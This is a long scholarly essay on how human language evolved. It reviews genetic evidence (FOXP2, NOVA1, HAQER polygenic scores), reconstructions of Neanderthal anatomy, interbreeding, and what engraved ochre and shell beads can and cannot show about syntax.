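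Having infinitely many sentences was probably of little practical use to early humans, and it doesn't require nesting. A language becomes infinite if speakers can repeat a word like "very" without limit, as in "very, very old," and a finite-state device can produce that repetition. Futrell and colleagues note that their grammar for Pirahã would also become infinite if some of its slots could repeat without limit.

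The practical benefit of nesting comes from the first few levels. A speaker who can go from "Ana's dog" to "Ana's brother's dog" can pick out many more animals, but after a few more possessors listeners lose track. Early humans limited to three levels would have talked almost exactly like humans with an unlimited rule but memory for only three, so natural selection could hardly have favored one group over the other based on their speech.

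Natural selection could have favored recursion over a separate rule for each level because of how children learn. A child with separate rules has to learn each one from examples, and examples of the third level are rare. A child who understands that a possessor can itself have a possessor can form longer phrases after hearing only "Ana's brother's dog." If recursion was a threshold, it was probably a threshold in how much a learner could get from a few sentences, and people could have benefited from it without ever saying a long one.

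## FOXP2 and the search for genes behind language

If one mutation gave humans recursion, all living people should carry it and chimpanzees should lack it. From 2001 many people thought the gene FOXP2 was a likely candidate, because geneticists had found that damage to it causes a disorder of speech and language. A year later, another group reported that the gene had changed in our lineage and that the new version had spread to everyone within the last 200,000 years. Later work has confirmed that the gene matters for speech, but not that it changed so recently.

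### The KE family

The disorder runs in a London family that researchers call KE. About half of its members across three generations have trouble making the rapid sequences of mouth movements that speech requires, and strangers find them hard to understand. They also misuse word endings and struggle with complicated sentences. Affected parents pass the disorder to about half of their children, as expected if one damaged copy of a single gene causes it.

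In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik reported that the affected members of the KE family had a specific problem with features such as tense and plural, and newspapers wrote about a "grammar gene". Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues then tested the family more broadly. The affected members did as badly with irregular past tenses such as "went", which people have to memorise, as with regular ones such as "walked", which follow a rule. They also had trouble copying mouth movements unrelated to speech, and on average they scored lower on tests of non-verbal intelligence. A fault confined to rules of grammar would not explain these results.

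In 2001 Cecilia Lai, Simon Fisher and their colleagues traced the KE family's speech and language disorder to a single changed letter of DNA in FOXP2. An unrelated boy with similar difficulties had a chromosome break that interrupted the same gene. Cells use FOXP2 to make a protein that attaches to DNA and turns other genes up or down. The KE mutation alters the part of the protein that attaches to DNA.

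Many animals without grammar also have FOXP2. Mice with a disrupted copy of the gene call abnormally, and young zebra finches imitate their tutors' songs inaccurately if researchers reduce its activity in one region of the brain. FOXP2 thus seems to help animals learn and control sequences of movement, which both speech and birdsong require.

Ordinary variation in FOXP2 doesn't seem to affect how well people use language. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* reports that none of 13 common variants correlated with language ability in a sample of 812 people whose ability varied widely.

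### A recent change that turned out to be old

In 2002 Wolfgang Enard, Svante Pääbo and their colleagues compared the FOXP2 protein across species. The human version differs from the mouse version at only three amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and from the chimpanzee version at two of those three. Two of the three changes therefore happened in the human lineage within the last six or seven million years.

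Enard and his colleagues also looked for signs of a selective sweep. When a useful variant spreads quickly, the DNA around it spreads too, leaving people with nearly identical DNA in that region. New mutations then slowly restore variation, but each is rare at first, so the region has an excess of rare variants. They found such an excess in 20 people. The Scientist's *Molecular evolution of language* reported their conclusion that the two amino-acid changes had probably become universal when modern humans emerged, or later. This matched the date required by a saltational account.

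In 2007 Johannes Krause and colleagues found the same two changes in the DNA of two Neanderthals from a cave in Spain. The simplest explanation is that modern humans and Neanderthals inherited them from a common ancestor more than half a million years ago. The review *FOXP2* adds that one of the changes also arose independently in some carnivores and bats, so it cannot by itself explain any uniquely human trait. Whales, which learn their calls, have neither change.

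In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and their colleagues re-examined the supposed sweep using hundreds of genomes from around the world. They found no evidence of recent selection on FOXP2 and concluded that the earlier result came from the mix of people in the sample, few of whom were African. A growing population accumulates rare variants throughout its DNA, so a sample drawn mostly from populations that expanded outside Africa can look as if a sweep had occurred. Henn says in Lab Manager's *Study Challenges Evolution of FOXP2 as Human-Specific Language Gene* that many medical and scientific studies are severely biased towards Europeans.

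The researchers stress in TheScienceBreaker's *Overturning the hypothesis for how humans evolved language* that they do not dispute the gene's role in speech. Their result also does not rule out that the two changes were useful, because a sweep that ended half a million years ago would have left little trace. Mice given the human version differed in learning and in nerve cells that connect the cortex with deeper parts of the brain, according to *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language*. The effect on their calls is less clear. One group found hardly any difference in adults, while another found some when it recorded them under more natural conditions.

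One recent change in FOXP2 could still have contributed to speech, though nobody has shown that it did. Nearly all living people have this variant, which may affect how active the gene is, and Neanderthals lacked it.

### NOVA1

NOVA1 is a much better example of a recent change. Its protein helps nerve cells edit RNA, the working copies of genes from which cells make proteins. It affects which pieces of a copy the cell keeps, so one gene can produce several proteins. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) studied the amino acid at position 197 of this protein. Most mammals have isoleucine there, as did the three Neanderthals and one Denisovan whose genomes they compared. Nearly all living people have valine. In a database of 650,058 human sequences, only six had the older version.

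The change must have spread before living human populations began to separate, a split that Tajima and colleagues date to about 200 ka. They estimate its selection coefficient at 0.00082, an advantage of about 0.08 per cent. Of 38 other changes of the same kind that they tested, 33 had a smaller advantage or none that they could detect. But 0.08 per cent is less than a hundredth of the 10 per cent advantage in Berwick and Chomsky's example, and a variant with so small an advantage would take hundreds of thousands of years to spread through a population.

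The evidence for any selection is also modest. The estimate has a p-value of 0.019, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur 1.9% of the time if there had been no selection. A separate test for an ancient sweep gave a p-value of 0.046, which Tajima and colleagues call only suggestive because they had tried several tests.

The researchers then edited mice to carry the human version. The mice developed normally and the protein attached to RNA as before, but the RNA editing differed in 720 places. The affected genes included four of the 22 linked to vocal behaviour in databases, compared with an average of fewer than one expected by chance.

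Week-old mice call when taken from their mother. Pups with the human version of FOXP2 called about as often as other pups, but their simplest calls were quieter, and their calls with jumps in pitch more often reached a high range. Mothers showed no preference between recordings of the two kinds of pup. When courting females, adult males with the human version made high calls with jumps that varied more in pitch than those of other males.

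Mouse calls are largely innate, and mice do not combine them into messages with new meanings, so these differences have little bearing on syntax. They do suggest that the human version of FOXP2 affects the brain, but the evidence from human cells is mixed. Some groups found differences when they put the older version into clusters of human brain cells grown in the laboratory, and another group found none.

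The six people with the older version would be a much better test. If they speak normally, the change cannot be necessary for language, at least when a person has one copy of each version. But the database is anonymous, so nobody can check how they speak. Erich Jarvis, who co-authored the study, told The New York Times (2025) that he would not call NOVA1 "the" language gene, and that it was one of the last steps in a longer process.

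### Old regulatory regions and the figure of 200

Most of the genome does not code for proteins. Some of this noncoding DNA affects when and where genes are active, so changes to it can alter the brain without altering any protein. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) looked for regions of this kind that matter for language.

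Casten and colleagues used polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants at many places in the genome, with each variant weighted by how strongly it correlated with a trait in an earlier, much larger study. The weights came from a study of cognitive performance in about 250,000 people. They divided the genome by when its parts had changed, from sequences that primates have kept for up to 65 million years to those that separate modern humans from Neanderthals. They then calculated a score for each part and compared it with scores from similar stretches of DNA that had not changed in the same way.

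The discovery sample was 350 children who had taken 17 language and cognitive tests between kindergarten and fourth grade. The clearest result came from human ancestor quickly evolved regions, or HAQERs, which make up less than 0.1 per cent of the genome. These regions changed rapidly after our lineage split from chimpanzees but before it split from Neanderthals. Children with higher HAQER scores were better at repeating spoken sentences, which is hard for a child who does not understand sentence structure.

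The University of Iowa (2026) announced that HAQERs have roughly 200 times more impact on language ability than any other region of the genome. The figure is a per-variant comparison. About 300,000 variants elsewhere in the genome explained 3.7 per cent of the differences in children's ability to repeat sentences. When the researchers added 1,763 variants in HAQERs, the total rose to 7.7 per cent. The HAQER variants thus explained nearly 190 times as much per variant as the others.

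As a group, HAQERs explained about as much as the rest of the genome, and more than 92 per cent of the differences between children remained unexplained. The per-variant ratio also depends on how many of the other 300,000 variants have no effect. If most have none, even a weak but real effect in a small region will look very large by comparison.

Casten and colleagues then looked for the effect in more than 100,000 other people. The table gives the share of differences between people that the HAQER score explains beyond what the rest of the genome explains. The figures for the last three groups are approximate, derived from the paper's reported p-values and sample sizes.

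| Group | People | Measure | Share explained by HAQERs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery sample | 350 | Repeating sentences | 4 per cent |
| American children in a long-term study | 5,625 | Recalling spoken words | 0.07 per cent |
| Participants in an autism study | 29,266 | Able to talk in short phrases or sentences | 0.02 per cent |
| British adults | 84,433 | Recalling sequences of numbers | 0.01 per cent |

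The effect is in the expected direction in every group, but it is more than fifty times smaller in the larger groups. Casten and colleagues attribute the difference to the short and varied tests in the later samples, and for the British adults they had to use weights from a smaller study of reading. These problems would weaken the result, though probably not by this much. Small samples also tend to exaggerate effects that researchers select because they stood out. The best estimate is therefore probably far below 4 per cent.

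It is also less certain that the effect is specific to language. HAQER scores did not correlate significantly with the children's non-verbal intelligence. But the estimates were 0.18 for repeating sentences and 0.06 for non-verbal intelligence, each with a margin of error of about 0.09, so the ranges overlap.

In a separate test that did not use the scores, Casten and colleagues looked at more than 2,000 people from the autism study and counted rare mutations that had changed a human-specific DNA letter back to the one our common ancestor with chimpanzees had. People with more of these reversals in HAQERs were more likely to have a language disorder and reached language milestones later, but they did not start walking later. This is better evidence that HAQERs matter for language, although it too concerns differences between people who all have the language capacity.

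The whole method has that limitation, because a change that everyone shares cannot explain why one person has better language skills than another. The scores are based on variants that still differ between people, which may have little to do with the changes that made HAQERs evolve so quickly. Casten and colleagues also found that HAQERs contain many variants linked to head size at birth, and that children with higher HAQER scores had more birth complications. HAQERs may therefore have changed because they affected brain growth, which benefited several abilities, including language.

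### Why lists of language genes give different dates

Other researchers begin with genes already connected to language and ask when selection acted on them. In *Natural selection and language genes in humans*, DeSalle, Lepski and colleagues (2026) pooled candidate genes from 33 earlier studies. They compared more than 100 of these genes across *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals, Denisovans and 34 other primate species, with a set of other genes as controls. Their tests compare mutations that alter a protein with mutations that leave it unchanged. If protein-altering mutations accumulate unusually fast on one branch of the family tree, selection may have favoured them there.

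DeSalle and colleagues found a burst of altered selection on the branch leading to the common ancestor of *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and Denisovans. Further bursts followed in the Neanderthal and Denisovan lineages, but little or no change in selection occurred in our own. Most of the genes involved affect synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The tests do not date these changes, but the branch with the first burst ended when the populations separated, 800 to 500 ka.

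The result depends on which genes count as language genes. One group the tests picked out includes three genes for calcium channels, which nerve cells use throughout the brain. One of them, CACNA1C, is also essential to the heartbeat. A commenter at Language Hat's *Natural Selection and Language Genes* objects that the label "language genes" assumes Neanderthals and Denisovans had language as we do. Another finds it odd that, on this account, they would have far outpaced our species in language ability.

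Small population size is a simpler explanation for the later bursts. Neanderthals and Denisovans lived in small populations, where selection is less effective at removing slightly harmful mutations, so protein changes would accumulate faster without improving any ability. One of the tests is designed to detect relaxed as well as intensified selection, so a burst need not be an improvement. The earlier burst is harder to explain this way, but it could reflect brain growth as easily as language.

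Kaczanowska, Ganglberger and colleagues (2022), in *Molecular archaeology of human cognitive traits*, mapped signs of selection onto the human brain and dated the earliest signatures of language to between 7.4 and 1.7 million years ago. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* reports that all the sweeps it found in ten genes for language impairment and dyslexia came after our split from archaic humans. Much of this disagreement may come from the methods, because a search for sweeps can detect only fairly recent ones, while a count of protein changes along a long branch will mostly pick up older events. The sweeps were also mostly at high frequency in one or more populations, and a variant that only some populations carry cannot explain an ability that everyone has.

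### How many changes are recent

Geneticists can also list every change that living people have and archaic humans lacked, without deciding in advance which genes matter. The list of protein changes is short. In 2014 Kay Prüfer and his colleagues counted 96 changed amino acids in 87 proteins that all living people seemed to share, and Tajima and colleagues cite a later count of 61 that are universal or nearly so. The number depends on how common a change must be to count, and on how many people geneticists have sequenced, since a larger sample sometimes includes someone with the older version. For example, a change in the gene TKTL1 once seemed to separate all living people from Neanderthals, but between 0.03 and 0.2 per cent of living people have the Neanderthal form.

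Prüfer's catalogue also contains about 3,000 changes that might affect how active genes are. Hardly anyone has tested what these do, so geneticists cannot yet rule out that a recent change was important to language. The findings so far fit a long history better, because the disorders and the scores involve many genes that also have other functions, and much of the relevant change seems to predate our split from Neanderthals.

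Saltationists have several answers. Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall (2013) argue in *Neanderthal language?* that FOXP2 has little to do with the central control of language and serves mainly to turn it into speech. This fits what is known about the KE family, and it means the age of the FOXP2 changes cannot date Merge. They also point out that archaic humans lacked the human variants of other supposed language genes, including ASPM and MCPH1. This argument is weaker, because many living people who speak normally lack the best-known variants of those two genes.

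Their quotation from a survey of brain evolution also gives only partial support. It refers to "several genetic events" that reshaped human brain development after the split from Neanderthals, which supports the idea that the change was recent but not that it was a single event.

The best answer is that the scores can't measure the effect of a mutation everyone carries, because it contributes nothing to differences between people. Berwick and Chomsky claim that one such mutation supplied Merge. Thousands of variants could affect vocabulary, memory and pronunciation even if that single change made syntax possible. The mutation could be among the 3,000 untested regulatory changes. It could also be older than the split from Neanderthals, if saltationists give up a recent date.

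This defence protects the theory from most of the genetic evidence, but it also leaves the theory without genetic support. One kind of evidence could still support it. Every baby has some 60 or 70 new mutations, so among the eight billion people alive, almost any single letter of DNA that changed in our lineage should have changed back in dozens. Carriers with one reversed copy would still have syntax if, as the theory requires, one copy of the new version is enough. But a child of related parents could inherit the reversal from both. If that child had words and normal intelligence but could not combine words into phrases, the gene responsible would be a serious candidate for Merge. Geneticists have not reported such a case, and they might never find one if the gene also does something a child needs to survive.

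## Whether Neanderthals and Denisovans had language

If Neanderthals and Denisovans had full language, they and our ancestors most likely inherited it from their shared ancestral population, 800 to 500 ka or earlier. Language by itself would then be too old to explain anything that later set *Homo sapiens* apart. If they lacked it, syntax could have arisen in our lineage alone, as saltationists originally proposed.

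In *On the antiquity of language*, Dediu and Levinson (2013) argue that the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans already had something close to modern speech and language, which had developed gradually through both genetic and cultural change. They argue that Neanderthals had modern speech, built words from meaningless sounds, and combined words in some systematic way. They allow that modern humans may have had faster speech, larger vocabularies or more complex syntax. In *Neanderthal language revisited*, Dediu and Levinson (2018) accept that newer genetic data point to some cognitive differences, but maintain that Neanderthals were fully articulate.

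Part of Dediu and Levinson's case concerns childhood, because children need years of dependence to learn a language. Remains of one Neanderthal family suggest that mothers had a child about every three years, much like modern hunter-gatherers. Newborn Neanderthals also had brains about as large as those of modern newborns, though they then grew differently. Dediu and Levinson mention one possible difference in learning. The gene MEF2A changed in our lineage within the last half million years and may have lengthened the period in which the brain adapts easily, so Neanderthal children may have had less time to learn a complex system.

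Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall reply in *Neanderthal language?* that a capacity for speech is not a proxy for language. A speaker also needs internal systems for syntax, meaning and sound, and connections from these systems to the mouth. Fossils preserve neither the systems nor the connections. They doubt that any evidence could support Dediu and Levinson's claims.

They are right about syntax, and Dediu and Levinson partly agree. Dediu and Levinson define language as the full set of abilities for relating sound to meaning and take no position on whether syntax depends on a special ability. But the reply also weakens the saltational account. If bones and genes cannot show whether Neanderthals had Merge, the premise that only modern humans have it must rest on archaeology alone.

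### Reconstructing a Neanderthal throat

To make the vowel in "see", a speaker pushes the tongue up towards the front of the palate, which narrows the mouth and widens the throat. The vowels of "ma" and "boot" need other extreme shapes. Adults can make all three easily because the tongue reaches down into the throat, and the horizontal and vertical parts of the vocal tract are about equally long.

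In 1971 the linguist Philip Lieberman and the anatomist Edmund Crelin reconstructed the vocal tract of a Neanderthal from La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France. They inferred the position of the larynx from the shape of the skull base, then used a computer program to try every shape the tract could take. According to *Evolution of the human tongue and emergence of speech biomechanics*, the tract could produce a wider range of vowels than chimpanzees use in their calls, but not the vowels in "ma", "see" and "boot".

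Other researchers have taken this to mean that Neanderthals could not speak. Ekström, Gärdenfors and colleagues (2025), in *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, call that a misunderstanding. Lieberman and his colleagues wrote in 1972 that Neanderthal language was an intermediate stage, suited at best to slow communication.

The skull base is a poor guide to the throat, because in living children the larynx continues to descend after the skull base has reached its adult shape. Robert McCarthy, a co-author of the 2025 review, later worked from the lengths of the face and neck instead. Neanderthals had long faces and short necks. When McCarthy reconstructed three of them with a throat as long as the mouth, the larynx ended up inside the chest, where no mammal has it. The same procedure placed the larynx in the neck for seven of eight early *Homo sapiens*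 skulls.

This supports Lieberman's conclusion, but the gap between Neanderthals and living people may be small. On McCarthy's most generous estimate, the horizontal part of a Neanderthal's vocal tract was 1.3 times as long as the vertical part. In a sample of 55 living adults, this ratio averaged 1.1 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the highest value was 1.24. If women's ratios follow a bell curve, roughly one woman in twenty would reach 1.3. Ekström and colleagues know of no adult speaker with a ratio that high, though the sample included only 27 women.

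Louis-Jean Boë and colleagues used a different simulation to argue that Neanderthals could produce every modern vowel. Bart de Boer and Tecumseh Fitch showed that this argument was circular. The program was based on modern adults and kept their tongue shapes, so any vocal tract would have passed the test.

A better test would begin with a realistic Neanderthal tongue. In *Predicting primate tongue morphology based on geometrical skull matching*, Alvarez, El Mouss and colleagues (2024) adapted a model of a living person's tongue to fit a baboon's skull. The predicted tongue was realistic even when the bones were the only baboon data they used. They chose a baboon because they could check the prediction against scans of the real animal, and they have not yet applied the method to a fossil.

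A limited set of vowels would not have prevented Neanderthals from having a large vocabulary. Ten consonants and two vowels make 20 simple syllables, enough for 8,000 three-syllable words. The more important question is whether different vocal tract proportions would have made fast, fluent speech harder to produce or understand, and Ekström and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this.

### The hyoid, the breath and the ear

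The hyoid is a small bone in the throat that anchors the tongue. A Neanderthal hyoid from Kebara Cave in Israel, about 60,000 years old and first described in 1989, looks modern. So do hyoids from El Sidrón and the much older Sima de los Huesos, both in Spain. The hyoid of an *Australopithecus* from Dikika in Ethiopia, more than three million years old, has an archaic shape. So does one from Castel di Guido in Italy that Dediu and Levinson attribute to *Homo erectus*, although it is no older than those from Sima de los Huesos.

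Dediu and Levinson connect the change in the hyoid's shape to the loss of air sacs, pouches that open into the vocal tract in many apes. In a model by de Boer, air sacs reduce the number of sounds a listener can tell apart. The effect may be small, because chimpanzees have air sacs and still make calls resembling the vowels of "ma" and "boot". Fitch accepts that the Neanderthal hyoid has a modern shape but denies that the shape shows where the bone sat in the throat. He also found that many mammals lower the larynx while calling, so its resting position is a poor guide to the sounds an animal can make.

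Speech also requires a quick breath in and a slow, controlled breath out. The canal in the spine that carries the nerves for the rib muscles is wide in modern humans and Neanderthals but narrow in a well-preserved *Homo erectus* boy from Nariokotome in Kenya. Dediu and Levinson see no likely reason for the wider canal except speech. This is among their better anatomical evidence, although gorillas can learn to control their breath well enough to play wind instruments. The canal for the nerve that moves the tongue is not useful evidence, because its size overlaps between humans and chimpanzees.

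The hearing evidence looked stronger until recently. In 2021 Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues scanned the skulls of five Neanderthals and modelled how much sound of each pitch would have reached the inner ear. The range that passed through best was about as wide as ours and wider than that of the Sima de los Huesos people. They concluded that Neanderthals had a capacity for speech similar to ours, assuming that a species hears best the sounds it uses to communicate. According to *Hearing loss genes reveal patterns of adaptive evolution*, humans are especially sensitive between 1 and 5 kilohertz and chimpanzees only between 1 and 2, so a wide range seemed to be a sign of speech.

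*Auditory thresholds compatible with optimal speech reception* reports direct measurements of the outer and middle ears of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. The apes' ears transmitted sound better than human ears did at speech frequencies. Chimpanzees may still hear some of them less well, because hearing also depends on the inner ear and the brain. But the fossil studies model only the outer and middle ear, where apes have no disadvantage. The human ear may have changed as a by-product of brain growth. The 2021 result therefore shows that Neanderthals could have heard speech well, but it is little evidence that they spoke.

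### Chemical marks on ancient DNA

Cells attach small chemical groups to DNA, a process called methylation, which can reduce the activity of nearby genes. Methylated and unmethylated DNA decay differently after death, so geneticists can estimate from the damage which parts of an ancient genome were methylated. In 2020 David Gokhman, Liran Carmel and colleagues compared 63 methylation maps of ancient and living humans with maps from six chimpanzees. They looked for methylation changes that arose in modern humans after the split from Neanderthals and Denisovans. These changes were especially common in genes that affect the face and the voice, including several involved in making cartilage.

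The researchers proposed that these changes helped shape the modern face and vocal tract. That fits McCarthy's reconstructions and would mean the modern vocal tract is recent. But they inferred each gene's function from the disorders that occur when it fails, and a cartilage gene that causes hoarseness when damaged also affects much of the skeleton. The marks on DNA from ancient bones may also differ from those in the same person's throat. Irving-Pease, Muktupavela and colleagues (2021) write in *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics* that it remains to be seen how well such methods predict the anatomy of archaic humans.

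### What interbreeding shows

About 2 per cent of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals, and people in Oceania have about another 5 per cent from Denisovans. Dediu and Levinson take this as a sign that the three groups were very similar. They quote the anthropologist John Hawks, who thinks there were high hundreds or low thousands of contacts, although in one model one mating every 12 to 77 generations is enough. Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall answer that closely related species often exchange a few genes.

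The children of these matings are better evidence. Some grew up among modern humans and had children of their own, which would have been difficult if they could not learn to talk. But the single-mutation theory can explain this. It holds that one copy of the new variant is enough for syntax, so every child of a modern parent with two copies would have had syntax. Only later descendants who inherited two archaic copies would have lacked it, and natural selection could have removed the archaic variant.

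Selection removed some Neanderthal DNA soon after the groups mixed, and geneticists can recover only 40 to 50 per cent of the Neanderthal genome from living people. Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey reported in 2014 that one of the longest stretches without Neanderthal DNA includes FOXP2. The stretch also contains other genes, and nobody knows which gene, if any, caused the loss. Interbreeding is therefore good evidence that the groups were biologically similar, but it doesn't show whether Neanderthals had syntax.

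Dediu and Levinson also suggest that living languages may contain traces of those spoken by archaic humans. Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall object that there is no evidence that interbreeding led to any difference in language between populations.

### A language score for ten archaic genomes

The 2026 study of HAQERs, the regulatory regions that changed rapidly in our lineage before the split from Neanderthals, applied its genetic scores to eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans. Their average HAQER score was 0.91 standard deviations above the mean, so variants associated with better language skills in living people seem to have been more common in archaic humans. Smithsonian magazine's *Did Neanderthals Have Language?* quotes co-author Jacob Michaelson as saying that such findings make the question of whether Neanderthals even spoke "very hard to sustain".

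Casten and colleagues also calculated the score for cognitive performance from the rest of the genome. The archaic average was 3.02 standard deviations below the mean, lower than about 99.9 per cent of living people. Few people who have studied Neanderthal tools would believe that Neanderthals were so limited. But if the low score is dismissed because the method does not work on Neanderthals, the high HAQER score is doubtful for the same reason. In randomly chosen regions similar to HAQERs, the scores of archaic and modern humans did not differ, so the HAQER result is not just a general shift, but this does not show that the variants had the same effects in Neanderthals.

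There are several reasons to doubt that polygenic scores, which predict a trait from many genetic variants, can show whether Neanderthals and Denisovans had language. Most variants in these scores have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with nearby variants that do, and this association weakens as DNA is reshuffled over the generations. Carlson, Rice and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic score accuracy in ancient samples*, add that studies of living people can measure only variants that living people still have, so they miss any that mattered only in the past. *The effect of long-range linkage disequilibrium on allele-frequency dynamics under stabilizing selection* notes that scores often predict much worse even in living populations distantly related to the one used to build them.

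Researchers can check polygenic scores for height against skeletons. In one study that Irving-Pease and colleagues describe, a score explained 6.8 per cent of the variation in thigh-bone length among ancient people, about a quarter of its accuracy in living people. The researchers attributed the drop to the poor quality of the ancient DNA. Neanderthals are much more distantly related to us than those people were, and nobody can test their grammar to check a score for language.

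The score also has a built-in bias, because where living people have two versions of a variant, archaic humans usually had the older one. A high archaic score may therefore mean only that the older versions in HAQERs are associated with slightly better performance in living people.

The predicted advantage would be tiny even if the score transferred perfectly. HAQER scores explained between 0.01 and 0.07 per cent of the differences between people in the larger samples. An increase of 0.91 standard deviations would therefore add less than half a point on a test scaled like an IQ test. With the 4 per cent figure from the first 350 children, it would add under three points. Casten and colleagues say the result needs careful interpretation and further validation.

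The finding that these regions changed before the split is more secure because it does not depend on the scores. It means that Neanderthals inherited much the same regions, but the regions may have spread because they promoted brain growth, as the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel suggests in Smithsonian magazine.

### Denisovans

Almost none of the anatomical evidence covers Denisovans. In 2021 their known remains were a few teeth, a jaw and small fragments of bone. In 2025 Qiaomei Fu and colleagues used proteins and DNA to identify a nearly complete skull from Harbin in north-eastern China as Denisovan, but it has no lower jaw, hyoid or neck bones.

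Most of what we can say about Denisovan language depends on ancestry. Denisovans were more closely related to Neanderthals than to us, so any language capacity that Neanderthals inherited from the ancestor they shared with us probably passed to Denisovans as well. If Neanderthals developed an ability only after they split from Denisovans, Denisovans may have lacked it.

### How well the evidence supports each answer

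The idea that Neanderthals had speech without any syntax has the least support. Darwin suggested that the voice first evolved for something like singing, and Neanderthals could in principle have had fine vocal control without combining words. But even two-word messages are useful, and wild apes combine calls. It is hard to see why people with brains as large as ours would have had words and never paired them.

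The view with the most support is that Neanderthals and Denisovans had some form of language, with at least the resources of protolanguage. Breath control, a long childhood and toolmaking techniques with too many steps for one person to have invented are all consistent with this view, and Ekström and colleagues report that researchers have long agreed that Neanderthals probably had a form of language. The Conversation's *How Neanderthal language differed from modern human* argues that Neanderthal language also had rules of word order, because such rules emerge in computer simulations when one generation learns from another. This is plausible for simple rules, but the argument assumes that Neanderthals learned the way the simulated learners do.

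The hypothesis that Neanderthals and Denisovans had full language is reasonable but has less support. In its favour, much of the known genetic change relevant to language predates their split from our lineage, and geneticists have not linked any later change to syntax. However, they have not tested most of the later changes, and researchers cannot tell from Neanderthal bones or genes whether Neanderthals could put one sentence inside another. A Neanderthal who could say "the cave where we slept" might have left the same remains as one who could say only "cave, we slept there."

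## What ornaments, engravings and tools show about language

Bones and genes leave open whether an extinct people had syntax, so archaeologists have looked for an answer in the things people made. Beads and engravings do not record sentences, and the argument from them to language usually takes four steps:

1. Somebody made or altered the object on purpose.
2. The object stood for something, such as the wearer's group.
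3. Other people knew what it stood for.
4. People could share such a meaning only if they had language, by which most proponents mean language with full syntax.

The linguist Rudolf Botha objects that each step needs its own "bridge theory", a reason to think that facts of one kind, such as wearing beads, go with facts of another kind, such as having syntax. The theory must be testable, supported by evidence and not invented just for this argument. Botha (2010), in *On the Soundness of Inferring Modern Language from Symbolic Behaviour*, finds no adequate theory for the last step, partly because defenders of that step underestimate how much people can express in simple language. A child who hears "shells, coast people" learns what a stranger's necklace means without any embedded clauses.

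Kuipers, Zwart and Soressi (2026) argue in *Symbolism Without Symbols?* that an ornament need not be a symbol. Archaeologists often reason that an object with no practical use must be an ornament, and that ornaments are symbols. The paper draws on a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A drawing of a house refers to a house by resembling it, and smoke is a sign of fire because fire causes it. A dove means peace only because people have agreed that it does, and of the three, only the dove is a symbol in Peirce's terms. Beads might show where a person came from in the way that an accent does, with no agreement about what they mean.

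### The engraved ochre of Blombos Cave

Ochre is an iron-rich rock that people ground for red pigment. Excavators have found more than 8,000 pieces of ochre-like material in Blombos Cave, on the South African coast, and a few have geometric patterns cut into them. Christopher Henshilwood and his colleagues dated the best-known pieces to about 77,000 years ago by using thermoluminescence on burnt stone tools from the same layers. This method measures the energy that stones have stored since they were last in a fire.

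The first step is secure, because roots and gnawing animals do not produce regular cross-hatching. *The evolution of early symbolic behavior in Homo sapiens* (Tylén, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2020) tested the second and third by showing people engravings from Blombos and from Diepkloof, a South African rock shelter where people engraved ostrich eggshells. The engravings span more than 30,000 years. Five experiments measured, among other things, how readily a pattern caught the eye, how well people could remember and copy it, and how easily they could tell it from other patterns.

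Later engravings were more eye-catching, easier to remember and more obviously made by humans, and they had a style particular to their site, but they were no easier to tell apart. Signs with different meanings have to look different, so Tylén and colleagues concluded that the engravings were decoration or traditions that marked a group. They found no clear indication that the engravings worked like words.

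In a follow-up, *The evolution of symbolic artefacts*, people copied the engravings in chains of nine generations, some as decoration, some as marks of group identity, and some to communicate a meaning. IFLScience's *100,000-Year-Old Symbolic Carvings Weren't An Early Form Of Written Communication* reports that only the drawings meant to communicate ended up unlike the originals. But the volunteers had grown up with writing and icons, so their drawings may show how literate people invent signs more than how anyone did 100,000 years ago.

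The experiments make the engravings poor evidence for language, but not evidence against it, because people with language also decorate things with meaningless patterns.

In *Earliest geometries*, Decembrini, Ottaviano and colleagues (2026) study the structure of engravings on ostrich eggshell instead of their meaning. They find that the engravers repeated parallel lines, rotated them to make crossings, and embedded these features in larger designs. This resembles the grouping of words into phrases, but a few fixed layers of pattern do not require recursion, and the parts of a pattern need not mean anything.

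Some engravings are also much older than our species. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, mentions a carved mussel shell from Java, about 540,000 to 440,000 years old, that archaeologists attribute to *Homo erectus*. Anyone who infers language from the Blombos lines has to explain why the Java shell is not evidence of language too. Kuipers and colleagues add that a single object cannot show what a whole species could do.

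### Shell beads

Francesco d'Errico and his colleagues argued in great detail that people deliberately made beads from the tick shells found at Blombos, which are the shells of a small sea snail (Kuipers 2022, *The problem with symbolic behaviour*). The holes are near the lip of the shell, where nobody would make them to get at the food. Wear on the shells shows that they rubbed against skin, thread and each other.

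| Site | Age (ka) | Shells |
|---|---|---|
| Bizmoune, Morocco | At least 142 | 33 in all, many of them this old |
| Skhul, Israel | 135 to 100 | 2 |
| Contrebandiers, Morocco | 122 to 96 | Many |
| El Mnasra, Morocco | 115 to 94 | Many |
| Qafzeh, Israel | 100 to 80 | 10, with natural holes, which people strung |
| Taforalt, Morocco | 82 | 32 |
| Blombos, South Africa | 75 | Several dozen |

The Bizmoune beads, reported in 2021, are the oldest known. The decay of uranium in mineral deposits gives them a minimum age slightly greater than 135 ka, one estimate of when living human populations began to separate. At El Mnasra, researchers dated the site by measuring radiation damage in grains of sand and animal teeth. *An improved chronology for the Middle Stone Age at El Mnasra cave* reports that people still used the cave between about 62 and 30 ka, but that the pierced shells had disappeared,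 although these people presumably still had language.

The later steps are harder to establish. Henshilwood and the philosopher Benoît Dubreuil connected beads with perspective-taking, since people who dress up have some idea of how others see them. But the man with severe aphasia had no working grammar and could still work out other people's false beliefs, so evidence of perspective-taking is not evidence of syntax.

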